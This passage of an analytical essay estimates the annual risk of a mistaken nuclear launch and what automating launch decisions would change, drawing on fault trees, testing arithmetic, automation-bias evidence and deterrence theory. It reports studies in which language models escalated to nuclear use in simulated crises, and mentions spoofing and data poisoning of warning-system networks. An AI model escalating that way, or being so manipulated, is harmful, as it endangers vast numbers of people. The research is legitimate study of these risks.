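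Averages give a rough estimate for the calm branch. Six threat assessment conferences in seven years is 0.86 a year, or 1.71 for two countries with similar systems. Over 37 years, that makes about 63 conferences, so the mean probability of promotion is 1/65. If the leader has a one-third chance of launching, the launch rate is 1.71 × 1/65 × 1/3, or 0.0088 a year.

Suppose false alarms have actually been half as common. The rate of conferences falls to 0.86 a year for the two countries together, but the record then contains only about 32 conferences without a promotion, so the estimated chance of promotion rises to 1/34. The result is 0.0084, almost the same as before. Barrett and colleagues also find in the full model that lower assumed alarm rates reduce the estimated risk less than proportionally. Better counts of past alarms would therefore do little to make the estimate of calm-time risk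 more precise. Reducing future alarms would lower the estimated risk much more, because the past record, and therefore the estimated chance of promotion, would stay the same.

### Deciding before anyone has explained the alarm

Barrett and colleagues assume that the annual probability of a crisis is between 0 and 6 per cent, and most likely 2 per cent. A probability of 2 per cent corresponds to one crisis in 50 years, and 6 per cent to three. They also assume that a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days. Under these assumptions, the two countries would be in crisis for an average of about 14 hours a year.

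They assume that both countries follow launch under attack in calm times and switch to launch on warning in a crisis. Launch on warning gives the leader more time to decide but weaker evidence of an attack.

In a crisis, what matters is whether operators can explain an alarm before the leader's time runs out. If it takes them y minutes on average, and the leader has w minutes, the model gives the probability that the alarm is still unexplained as

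e^(−w/y)

The most likely value of y is 3.5 minutes. The table combines this value with the most likely decision times under launch on warning, which come from Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013).

| Apparent attack | Minutes to decide | Alarms still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, aimed at the United States | 20.25 | 0.3% |
| Land-based missiles, aimed at Russia | 16 | 1% |
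| Submarine missiles, aimed at the United States | 3.25 | 40% |
| Submarine missiles, aimed at Russia | effectively 0 | nearly 100% |

At the average 1977–1983 rate, the two countries would hold about 17 display conferences on possible threats during a crisis of average length. If half of the alarms looked like submarine attacks, about six would not be explained in time. The same six alarms would not escalate further in calm times.

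The model can overstate the risk from this branch because it averages over time. It multiplies the rate of alarms by the share of time spent in crisis, which treats dangerous alarms as evenly spread over the years, but they would cluster during crises. Suppose a crisis occurs once in 50 years and produces two mistaken launches on average. Averaging over time gives 0.04 mistaken launches a year, but the probability of a mistaken launch in any year can't exceed 0.02, the probability of a crisis. The error is small if a mistaken launch is unlikely even in a crisis, and grows as mistaken launches become more likely.

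### Results

Most of the inputs are ranges, so Barrett and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation. They ran the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a value for every uncertain input and working through the tree, which produced a distribution of answers. For display conferences, each run used the count from one of the seven years in NORAD's record. For threat assessment conferences, each run used zero a year with probability 4/7 and two a year with probability 3/7.

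Barrett and colleagues report results for two sets of assumptions. In the main case, leaders might believe a false alarm at any time. In the alternative, they would never launch in response to one except during a crisis.

| Annual probability of a mistaken launch | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |
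| Median if one country moves its submarines back | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Median if both do | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Median if one country lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Median if both do | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The mean is the figure to use for expected loss. In the main case it is about twice the median because a minority of runs produce very high probabilities. The figures cover a launch by either country, so an analyst estimating m₀ for one country should use only that country's share. In a crisis, Russia's share would probably be the larger one because its decision times are shorter.

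The estimates range from one mistaken launch in 5,000 years to one in 14 years. Barrett and colleagues found that the result varied most closely with the decision times for display-level alarms, the number of threat assessment conferences a year, the split between apparent land-based and submarine attacks, and the probability that a leader launches. The last input describes a decision that delegation could hand to a machine. Terrorism had little influence on the result, although its probability is very uncertain. In the main case, the median rate of false alarms that reach the leader is 0.01 a year from ordinary errors and 0.0006 a year from terrorist attacks.

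Moving submarines back has a large effect because it lengthens the shortest decision times in the table. If submarines stay far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles take as long to arrive as land-based ones, a leader facing an apparent submarine attack has many more minutes to decide. The number of alarms stays the same, but operators can explain more of them in time. When both countries do this, the median falls by two thirds in the main case and by nine tenths in the crisis-only case.

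The model assumes that a country never launches on a false alarm while its forces are at lowered alert, so the risk falls by about half if two countries each spend half their time at that level. Pavel Podvig, who proposed lowering alert levels, wanted the changes to be secret so that an attacker could not time a strike for when the other side was off alert.

Both measures could create other dangers. A country might promise to keep its submarines at a distance and then use them for a surprise attack, or learn to detect when the other side had lowered its alert. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), the authors' research group, says that anyone recommending either measure should first examine its effect on other risks, including deliberate nuclear war. In terms of the earlier formula, the model estimates the change in m but not any change in a.

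### Checking the result against 37 years without a launch

Between 1975 and 2012, neither country launched on a false alarm. If the annual probability had been very high, that would have been a remarkable piece of luck, so the record sets a rough upper limit. Let u be the annual probability at which n years without a launch would have only a 5 per cent chance. Then (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore

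u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 37, u is 0.08, or 8 per cent a year. At 95 per cent confidence, dividing three by the number of years gives approximately the same result. The model's mean of 2 per cent is well below 8 per cent, but so is almost any estimate that people take seriously. Barrett and colleagues concede that many readers will find 8 per cent too high to be a useful check.

The uniform-prior formula gives an average rather than an upper limit. After 37 years without a launch, that average is 1/39, or 2.6 per cent a year. By 2026 the record is 51 years long, which lowers the average to 1.9 per cent and the upper limit to 5.7 per cent, assuming the risk has stayed constant.

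A calculation that uses only the number of years therefore gives a result close to the fault tree's mean. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tree uses the same uniform prior for its most important unknown steps, and the Jeffreys prior would cut the 2.6 per cent to 1.3 per cent. The tree is more useful for comparing measures, such as moving submarines, than for estimating the total.

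The record of 37 years without a mistaken launch could also narrow the model's range. If the annual risk were 7 per cent, the chance of such a record would be only 7 per cent, whereas at 0.9 per cent a year it would be 72 per cent. An analyst could weight each of the 10,000 runs by that chance, which would lower the mean because runs with higher annual risks would count for less. Barrett and colleagues compare only their final average with the record.

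### Two earlier models

Marsh's calculation shows how much the estimated risk depends on the assumption that sensors fail independently. For launch on warning, she counts the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms, a rate of about one a year. A president who responded to each by launching, without waiting for confirmation from a second kind of sensor, would start an accidental war after about a year. She calls this a lower bound on the time until war, because a false alarm would have to last long enough to persuade the president.

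Under launch under attack, false alarms from two sensor systems must overlap for at least three minutes, the assumed time needed to carry out a launch order. For land-based missiles, the second alarm must therefore begin within about 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the probability of this overlap is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051, and the expected wait for one is 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, the window is nine minutes and the expected wait is 58,400 years.

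These are meant as minimum waiting times, but they hold only if the two alarms are independent. A common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several safeguards at once, would break that assumption. If one false alarm in a thousand came from a fault that produced matching signals in both systems, the wait for land-based missiles would drop from 19,467 years to about 950. Marsh's figure of 19,467 years is equivalent to 0.005 per cent a year, compared with a median of 0.9 per cent in the 2013 model. The estimates differ mostly because Marsh calculates how often two independent errors would coincide, while Barrett and colleagues start with actual alarms that reached a threat assessment conference and estimate how many would go further.

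Wallace and colleagues estimated about a 50 per cent chance of a sufficiently severe false alarm during a lengthy crisis, but their estimate does not cover how often such crises occur. If a lengthy crisis began in 2 per cent of years, such alarms would occur at a rate of about 1 per cent a year. If leaders launched in response to half of them, the rate of mistaken launches would be 0.5 per cent a year, which is between the median and the mean of the 2013 model's crisis-only case.

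Marsh objected to earlier work by two of the three, Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, because they counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. By that definition there were 78 false alarms in 1979, a year with two threat assessment conferences. She also criticised their assumption that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm stayed unresolved for too long. Barrett and colleagues draw on both approaches. They count only threat assessment conferences in calm times and add unresolved display-level alarms in a crisis. In both cases, they assume a leader decides whether to launch after an alarm.

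### Old data and missing routes to war

The alarm counts were already three decades old in 2013. NORAD had released no more since the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues had to assume that the rates had not changed much. They caution that the lack of published false alarms doesn't mean there were none, and mention other lapses that did become public. In 2007 an American bomber flew with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles loaded by mistake, and in 2010 launch officers lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for 45 minutes.

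The model has no comparable counts for Russia. It assumes that Russian equipment and procedures work much like American ones, apart from the shorter decision times. It also assumes that most inputs are independent and that terrorists would not time their attacks to coincide with a crisis. The formula for unexplained alarms is based mainly on mathematical reasoning, with little data on how long operators take.

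Barrett and colleagues think their model's figures for crises and nuclear terrorism are probably too high, and that its uniform ranges exaggerate some of the other probabilities. These errors would raise the estimated risk, but the model also leaves out many ways the system could fail, which would lower it. Barrett's later work adds fault trees for an escalating conventional war and for a false indication of attack from Perimeter. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to rely more on the ranges and the general pattern than on any single figure. Five years after the model appeared, Baum and colleagues described 14 routes to nuclear war but declined to quantify any of them because that would have required too much guesswork.

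## Estimating how an automated system would err

Barrett and colleagues' fault tree describes a system in which people make the decisions. To find m₁, the rate of mistaken launches under delegation, an analyst has to know how many of those people the machine replaces and how often the machine is wrong.

### What the human step is worth

The simplest automatic system launches on every alarm serious enough that a leader would have had to decide whether to launch, so its probability of launching on such an alarm is 1. For a human leader, Barrett and colleagues use 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of past alarms on which leaders declined to launch. They don't compare this with the automatic system's probability, but the figures imply that replacing the leader with this system multiplies the rate of mistaken launches by n + 2.

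By their count, only the 1995 alarm reached a leader, so n is 1 and the factor is 3. With the average figures for calm times, automating launch decisions in both countries would raise the combined rate of mistaken launches from 0.0088 to 0.026 a year, or from one in 114 years to one in 38. If only one country automated, the increase would be half as large, about 0.009 a year. That is still nearly 3,000 times the limit in the earlier illustration, which was one additional mistaken launch in 333,000 years.

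Counting all four serious alarms as refusals gives n = 4 and a factor of 6. This is hard to justify, because officers stopped the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 before any leader had to decide, and the tree already includes the officers' role at an earlier step. The choice of prior matters about as much. With the Jeffreys prior, the factor is 2n + 2, which is 4 after one refusal and 10 after four. For a crisis, the uniform prior gives a factor of only 2 because there are no refusals on record, not because leaders have behaved rashly.

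The range around these averages is also very wide. Under the uniform prior, after one refusal, there is a 90 per cent probability that the chance of launch lies between 2.5 and 78 per cent. At the upper end, the leader reduces mistaken launches by a factor of 1.3, and at the lower end by a factor of 40.

If a better machine accepts only a share q of the false alarms, replacing the leader with it multiplies the rate by q(n + 2). With n = 1, a machine that rejects more than two in three false alarms does better than the leader. This threshold is low because a single refusal is little evidence of good human judgement.

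These estimates assume that the officers stay in place. In the averages above, they let about one threat assessment conference in 65 go further. A machine that launched on anything that now triggers such a conference would replace the officers as well as the leaders, and would multiply the rate of mistaken launches by 65 × 3, or 195. The two countries would then make about 1.7 mistaken launches a year. On these figures, officers prevent far more mistaken launches than leaders do, so replacing both would add far more risk than replacing only the leaders.

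### When one fault defeats every check

A designer could add checks to the machine, but common-cause failures limit how much they help.

Suppose two checks each miss one false alarm in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss one in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures come from a cause that defeats both. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. The probability that both fail is then

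0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

which is 11 times the independent figure. If the same cause also defeated a third check, adding it would lower the result only to 0.0010, although independence would promise one in a million. After the second check, nearly everything depends on the beta factor, and for a nuclear warning system an analyst would largely have to guess it.

Lin describes a common cause of error in the data. He thinks an AI that combined all early-warning data to judge whether an attack was under way would "almost certainly" have accepted the 1979 training tape as real. A realistic tape contains the data that sensors would produce in a real attack, so comparing more sensors would only produce more agreement. Someone had to look outside the data to recognise the tape. Lin worries that such a system would give leaders false confidence. The danger is greater with automatic launch,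 because nobody would be left to question whether the data was real.

The details of the incident limit Lin's argument. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* cites an American diplomatic account from the time, which says that built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. Air-defence aircraft had taken off, but none carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert. Officers had asked the satellite and radar stations what they could see. An engineer could give a machine the same check by connecting it to every station over a separate line, so that it could compare the stations' data with the data from a tape loaded at headquarters. Lin's conclusion holds for a machine that gets all its data from the computer running the tape, or from a source already affected by the same error.

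Separate lines still feed into one program. Running that program on three computers protects against a broken chip like the one in 1980, but if the program itself is wrong, all three copies will make the same mistake. Three different programs may also share many errors if they are trained on the same data.

Eurasia Review also describes a hypothetical case in which AI tools turn one error into several apparent confirmations. An AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from a military exercise. Another turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label disappears along the way, and an officer sees three consistent documents about an attack that never happened. If each document were 1,000 times more likely to appear during a real attack than otherwise, an officer who treated the three as independent would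 multiply the odds of attack by a billion. Because all three come from one source, the correct multiplier would be no more than 1,000. The article recommends labels that stay attached to exercise data, and trials in which testers deliberately insert faults.

### How many tests would be enough

One proposed ceiling for the risk of a mistaken launch is 1 in 10 million a year. If two serious false alarms occur each year, the system can misclassify at most 1 in 20 million of them as real.

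Testers could try to prove this by feeding it simulated false alarms. The arithmetic is the same as for the years without a launch. For 95 per cent confidence that the machine accepts no more than a small share q of false alarms, the number of independent trials it must pass without a failure is

N ≈ 3/q

With q at 1 in 20 million, N is about 60 million. The table shows how the number changes with the standard.

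| Standard for the machine | Highest acceptable q | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the estimate for a leader | 1 in 3 | 8 |
| As good as the estimate for officers | 1 in 65 | 193 |
| One mistaken launch in 10,000 years | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| One in 333,000 years | 1 in 667,000 | 2 million |
| One in 10 million years | 1 in 20 million | 60 million |

A single failure would raise the last figure to about 95 million. If the engineers corrected the fault, they would, strictly speaking, have to start again because the corrected machine would be a different one.

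At two real alarms a year, 60 million would take 30 million years to accumulate. A simulation running one alarm a second would complete that many trials in just under two years, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

Arming the machine only in crises would reduce the number of trials needed. Barrett and colleagues' assumptions imply that the two countries are in crisis for about 14 hours a year on average. If alarms were no more common during crises than at other times, the machine would face about one alarm every 300 years, and 96,000 trials would be enough to meet the strictest standard. But crises may well produce more alarms, and testers have even less experience with those.

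A machine that never launched would pass all of these trials, so testers also have to run it through simulated attacks. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it responds to at least 95 per cent of attacks, they need 59 correct responses in a row. Testers therefore need about a million times as many simulated false alarms as simulated attacks. The attacks may be harder to simulate accurately, because nobody has ever recorded the sensor data from a real attack.

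### Simulated alarms and real ones

The trials have to resemble conditions in service, but all four serious alarms had causes that designers failed to guard against. Horowitz and colleagues give an example from ordinary military software, in which eight F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007.

A small gap in the simulator can leave the risk too high, however many simulated trials the machine passes. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator leaves out a kind of false alarm that would fool the machine, and that 1 in 100 alarms in actual use would be of that kind. The risk from this gap is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 per alarm, which is 200 times the strictest limit.

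The kind of software affects what can go wrong. Older automated systems follow handwritten rules that engineers can inspect, but Horowitz and colleagues note that these systems often perform poorly in situations their designers didn't foresee. Machine-learning systems find patterns in data, and Lin writes that people generally cannot follow how an advanced one reaches a conclusion. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification would remove one source of error, but the specification itself could still fail to separate attacks from false alarms.

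Random testing is even less informative when an adversary is trying to cause errors. Horowitz and colleagues describe spoofing, in which someone feeds a neural network data designed to make it confidently misidentify what it sees, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the examples it learns from. In 2019 they knew of no complete remedy for spoofing. If one possible input in a billion fools the network, 60 million random trials have only about a 6 per cent chance of including that input, but an adversary who finds it can use it at will.

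A state planning an attack would want the machine to miss the attack and fail to retaliate. A terrorist group, or a third country that hoped two rivals would destroy each other, might want to cause a mistaken launch. An analyst can't estimate either risk from the frequency of ordinary faults, because both depend on what an adversary wants and how well it understands the machine.

### Where a machine could do better

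People also fail in ways that are hard to test. They get tired and panic, and a leader may have to decide minutes after waking. A machine doesn't have these weaknesses, and it can compare far more sensor data in the time available. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation has improved safety and reliability in airliners and nuclear power plants. They think that, properly used, it could also make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time.

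Some of this benefit would appear in the fault tree as a shorter time to explain an alarm. For an apparent submarine attack on the United States, software that cut the average time from 3.5 minutes to two would halve the share of alarms still unexplained when the leader must decide, from 40 to 20 per cent. Software that overloaded operators with information and raised the average time to five minutes would increase that share to 52 per cent.

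A state could also require the person and the machine to agree before launching. The next table assumes that a leader launches on a third of false alarms and responds to 80 per cent of attacks, that a machine launches on 10 per cent of false alarms and responds to 95 per cent of attacks, and that their errors are independent. The machine's figures are invented.

| Who can order a launch | Launches on a false alarm | Responds to an attack |
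|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 33% | 80% |
| Machine alone | 10% | 95% |
| Both must agree | 3% | 76% |
| Either is enough | 40% | 99% |

Requiring agreement cuts mistaken launches by 90% and reduces reliability by four percentage points. In the units of the earlier cost example, mistaken launches under the present system account for a loss of 50 a year, so this arrangement would prevent 45 of that loss and add 4 through failed retaliation. The machine can only prevent a launch, which is the reverse of what advocates of a dead hand want.

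### When people defer to the machine

The 3 per cent figure assumes that the leader judges the warning independently, which automation bias makes less likely. If the leader simply follows the machine in a share b of cases, the chance of a launch on a false alarm is

0.1 × [b + (1 − b)/3]

The rate of mistaken launches is 6.7 per cent at b = 0.5 and 9.3 per cent at b = 0.9. At the higher value, the veto reduces mistaken launches by a factor of only 1.07 compared with the machine alone, rather than 3. Even complete deference would be an improvement on the leader deciding alone in this example, because the machine is better than the leader. Deference makes matters worse if the machine is worse than the person it replaces, or if the state accepted a weaker machine because it expected a human veto to catch the errors.

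The experimental evidence comes mostly from outside nuclear command. Horowitz and colleagues cite flight-simulator experiments in which people with very good but imperfect automation made more mistakes. They missed problems the system had not flagged, and trusted it over their own judgement even when their training suggested the plane might be in danger. After the Patriot shootdowns, US Army investigators found that operators had a culture of "trusting the system without question". The army now trains them on similar scenarios.

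In 1983, by contrast, the Soviet system gave its warning the "highest" confidence, and Petrov, the duty officer, rejected it. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. That is far above what the base rate would justify, but below the break-even probability of 83 per cent in the earlier example. One officer's good judgement isn't enough to estimate b.

People may also trust a machine too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human forecasters to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm perform better, and lost confidence in it faster than in humans when it erred. A leader with this attitude would gain little from a system that correctly identified a false alarm.

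A recent American case shows how a machine's error can pass through several people. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reports that a false report about a Chinese ship set off preparations for a military operation during the war with Iran. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises the CNN account. An analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, the kind commanders usually trust, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error.

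The human safeguard worked, but only at the last moment, and the standard format had hidden the best reason for doubt. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, one of CNN's sources said that such errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and several said that young analysts were especially likely to trust these tools without enough questioning. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of correct AI-assisted reports, which nobody has published.

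The operation against the ship could have started the kind of crisis in which false alarms are most dangerous, even though it had nothing to do with launch authority. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could contribute to nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

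### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several researchers have tested how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave in simulated nuclear crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The models played 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

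The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule that simulated accidents escalated its chosen move.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though Payne cautions that the two groups of games also had different scenarios. Still, tests without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 seem restrained, and a decision to launch under attack always has a deadline.

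The rules may have encouraged escalation, because the side that made the more aggressive move gained territory. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to this rule and to the forced accidents. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a similar crisis but let the models set their own goals. The models avoided war, and did so again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

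Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a different explanation, which is that models learn from texts containing much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson made only a few runs of each version and say they can't tell which explanation is right. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of runs of more detailed scenarios, with military doctrine and historical cases as background. In these runs, nuclear use was usually limited and most often ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

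*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Each model chose to use them in under 2 per cent.

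Part of the contrast with Payne's 95 per cent arises because his figure counts games rather than individual choices. The two sides in his games made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being to use nuclear weapons, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use.

The models' answers in the benchmark were also unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Asking several times and taking the majority answer would reduce this randomness, but would not remove a consistent tendency. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

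Changing the question also changed the results. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in strategy. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised one model's rate by 8 percentage points. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, though language should matter even less than these details to a sound decision. In that test only one side had nuclear weapons, so nuclear retaliation was impossible.

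These studies measure which action a model chooses in a crisis, not how often it mistakes a false alarm for an attack, so their results can't be used to estimate m₁. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to score the models against and no human answers to compare them with, so even a high rate of nuclear threats doesn't show that a model is more dangerous than an official. A launch system also might not use a language model. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though he adds that such models already advise human strategists.

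The studies are more relevant to that advisory role, where an unstable or aggressive recommendation could reach a leader who tends to defer to it. An experiment on launch decisions would have to give the machine and trained officers the same sensor data and few minutes to decide. Almost all the warnings would have to be false, and the experimenters would count the mistaken launches and missed attacks for both the machine and the officers.

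## Estimating what delegation would add to deterrence

A dead hand is supposed to make retaliation more certain after an attack, and to make an attack less likely because the enemy expects that retaliation. In the annual-cost formula, the benefit of more certain retaliation depends on F, the loss from failing to retaliate, and the benefit of preventing attacks depends on a, the expected number of attacks a year. An analyst needs to estimate the two benefits separately because F may be zero or negative.

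### What retaliation is worth after an attack

Once the warheads have exploded, retaliation can't undo the damage. It could still save lives if it destroyed missiles that the attacker had kept in reserve, or stopped an invasion. It would also kill a great many people, most of whom had no say in the attack. Let S be the number of lives that retaliation saves, K the number of foreigners it kills, and w the weight the analyst gives a foreign life compared with one at home. Counting only deaths,

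F = S − wK

If retaliation would save 2 million compatriots and kill 50 million foreigners, F is positive only when w is below 0.04, which means valuing one compatriot's life above the lives of 25 foreigners. If all lives count equally, F is minus 48 million, and failing to retaliate is the better outcome.

S is probably low for a dead hand. Perimeter reportedly passes on launch authority only after nuclear explosions on home territory and a loss of contact with the leadership. By then, the attacker could have fired or moved the weapons it had held back. Some people value retaliation as punishment or as a warning to future aggressors. An analyst can add that value to F, but should say how many deaths the added value is supposed to justify.

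The next table uses the earlier example, in which delegation raised the reliability of retaliation from 80 to 95 per cent and the rate of mistaken launches from one every 100,000 years to one every 50,000. It shows how far the attack rate, initially 1 in 10,000 a year, would have to fall for delegation to break even.

| Value of retaliation after an attack | Fall in attacks needed |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the damage from the attack, as in the earlier example | 7% |
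| Nothing | 10% |
| Negative: all lives count, and retaliation does as much damage as the attack | 18% |

The last row also counts the foreigners killed by a mistaken launch, which doubles D. In that case, attacks would have to fall by 8 per cent even if delegation added no mistaken launches, because more reliable retaliation means more deaths whenever deterrence fails. In all three cases, delegation is worthwhile only if it prevents attacks.

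### The commitment argument

A government wants its enemy to expect retaliation for an attack, but once attacked, it may have no good reason to retaliate. An enemy who foresees this may doubt the threat. Schelling argued that a government can therefore gain by giving up its freedom to choose. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies this idea to automated launch using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

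Governments have other ways to commit themselves, such as making public threats, keeping forces on high alert and giving officers advance authority to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz say American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan granted such authority in various circumstances. All these methods still leave the launch decision to a person. An automated system would remove more of that choice, although people would design it, switch it on and might be able to override it.

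Schelling also described two climbers roped together. One can't credibly threaten to jump, but can move closer to the edge, raising the risk that both will fall. A dead hand creates a similar shared risk because it may launch by mistake. That risk could help a state that wants to frighten an opponent into concessions. But it does little to deter a surprise attack, since the opponent can't prevent a mistaken launch by choosing not to attack.

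A simple model shows when greater certainty would deter an attack. Suppose an attacker gains V from striking first, loses L if the victim retaliates, and thinks retaliation has probability s. Striking looks worthwhile only if V is greater than sL, so deterrence holds when

s > V/L

If the attacker would lose ten times what it could gain, a 10 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. Raising s from 80 to 95 per cent would change an attacker's decision only if it valued its gain at between 80 and 95 per cent of its loss. Few governments would value any conquest that highly. A government that already expected to be attacked might value striking first that highly, because waiting would also look disastrous.

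The attacker's belief may also rise by less than the true reliability does. If k is the chance that the attacker knows about the machine, and b is its confidence that the machine is real and works, then s rises by

k × b × (r₁ − r₀)

With k at 0.9, b at 0.5 and a true improvement of 15 percentage points, the attacker's estimate rises by less than 7 points.

### Would the enemy know, believe and care?

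If the machine is secret, k is zero and the machine has no deterrent effect. *Dr. Strangelove* satirizes this problem with a Soviet doomsday machine that has been built but not yet announced. Moscow also kept Perimeter secret, so the Cold War record is not evidence that a dead hand deters anyone.

Announcing an automated launch system would not be enough to convince other countries that it was real. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to. It cites an American law calling for a human in the loop, and a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The article offers these points as reassurance, but they also give an enemy reason to doubt a claim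 that launch is automatic.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz agree that a state would find it very hard to prove such a claim. It could hardly publish the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. They think intercepted communications, a leader's public commitment, or a history of distrust between an autocrat and the army could make the claim more believable. They also argue that a reasonable chance that the machine is real might be enough to worry an enemy.

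A bluff could create the same worry. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* suggests that pretending to have delegated might be the best strategy, because rivals can't check. A bluff that rivals believe has the same deterrent effect as a real machine and adds no mistaken launches by the state's own forces. For deterrence alone, a real machine is better only if it produces evidence that a bluffer couldn't fake. The more rivals suspect bluffing, the less even a true claim deters them.

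The remaining premise is that the enemy would doubt retaliation without delegation. Lowther and McGiffin base it on the shrinking time to respond, but a state with submarines at sea doesn't have to respond quickly. Suppose it has four on patrol, and an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the four outcomes are independent, at least one submarine survives 99.8 per cent of the time. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a breakthrough in detection exposes all four, the figure falls to 95 per cent, which is the reliability assumed for the machine.

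AI could make a breakthrough in tracking submarines more likely by analysing data from large numbers of sensors. Rethink Priorities doubts that this would be enough for a first strike, because the attacker would have to destroy all the submarines at almost the same time. It adds that the United States could reportedly track Soviet submarines from their bases for much of the Cold War, and no nuclear strike followed.

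Surviving submarines guarantee the means to retaliate, but someone still has to give or carry out the order. Britain addresses this by giving its submarine captains letters that tell them what to do after a nuclear strike. A captain might refuse, or the letter might say not to fire, but an attacker who relied on either would risk losing its own cities if it guessed wrong. Delegation adds most to deterrence for a state that has few weapons likely to survive, or whose leaders the enemy firmly expects not to retaliate. Even for such a state, an automated system can't fire missiles that the first strike has destroyed. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger retaliatory forces as the surest protection against pressure from automated threats.

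### Experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Every respondent first read a version in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses them. Putin keeps control of the decision in the human version of this threat, while in the automated version an AI system will launch if Russia's warning sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft.

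The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, with about 400 reading each version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, so the two versions were more alike. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of parliament (MPs), who each read both versions in random order.

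The table compares the automated threat with the explicit human one.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | up 12.3 points | up | up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Opposition to crossing the line | up | not significant | up 0.18 on a seven-point scale |
| Perceived chance of mistaken nuclear use | up over 13 points | up | up 1.6 points, not significant |

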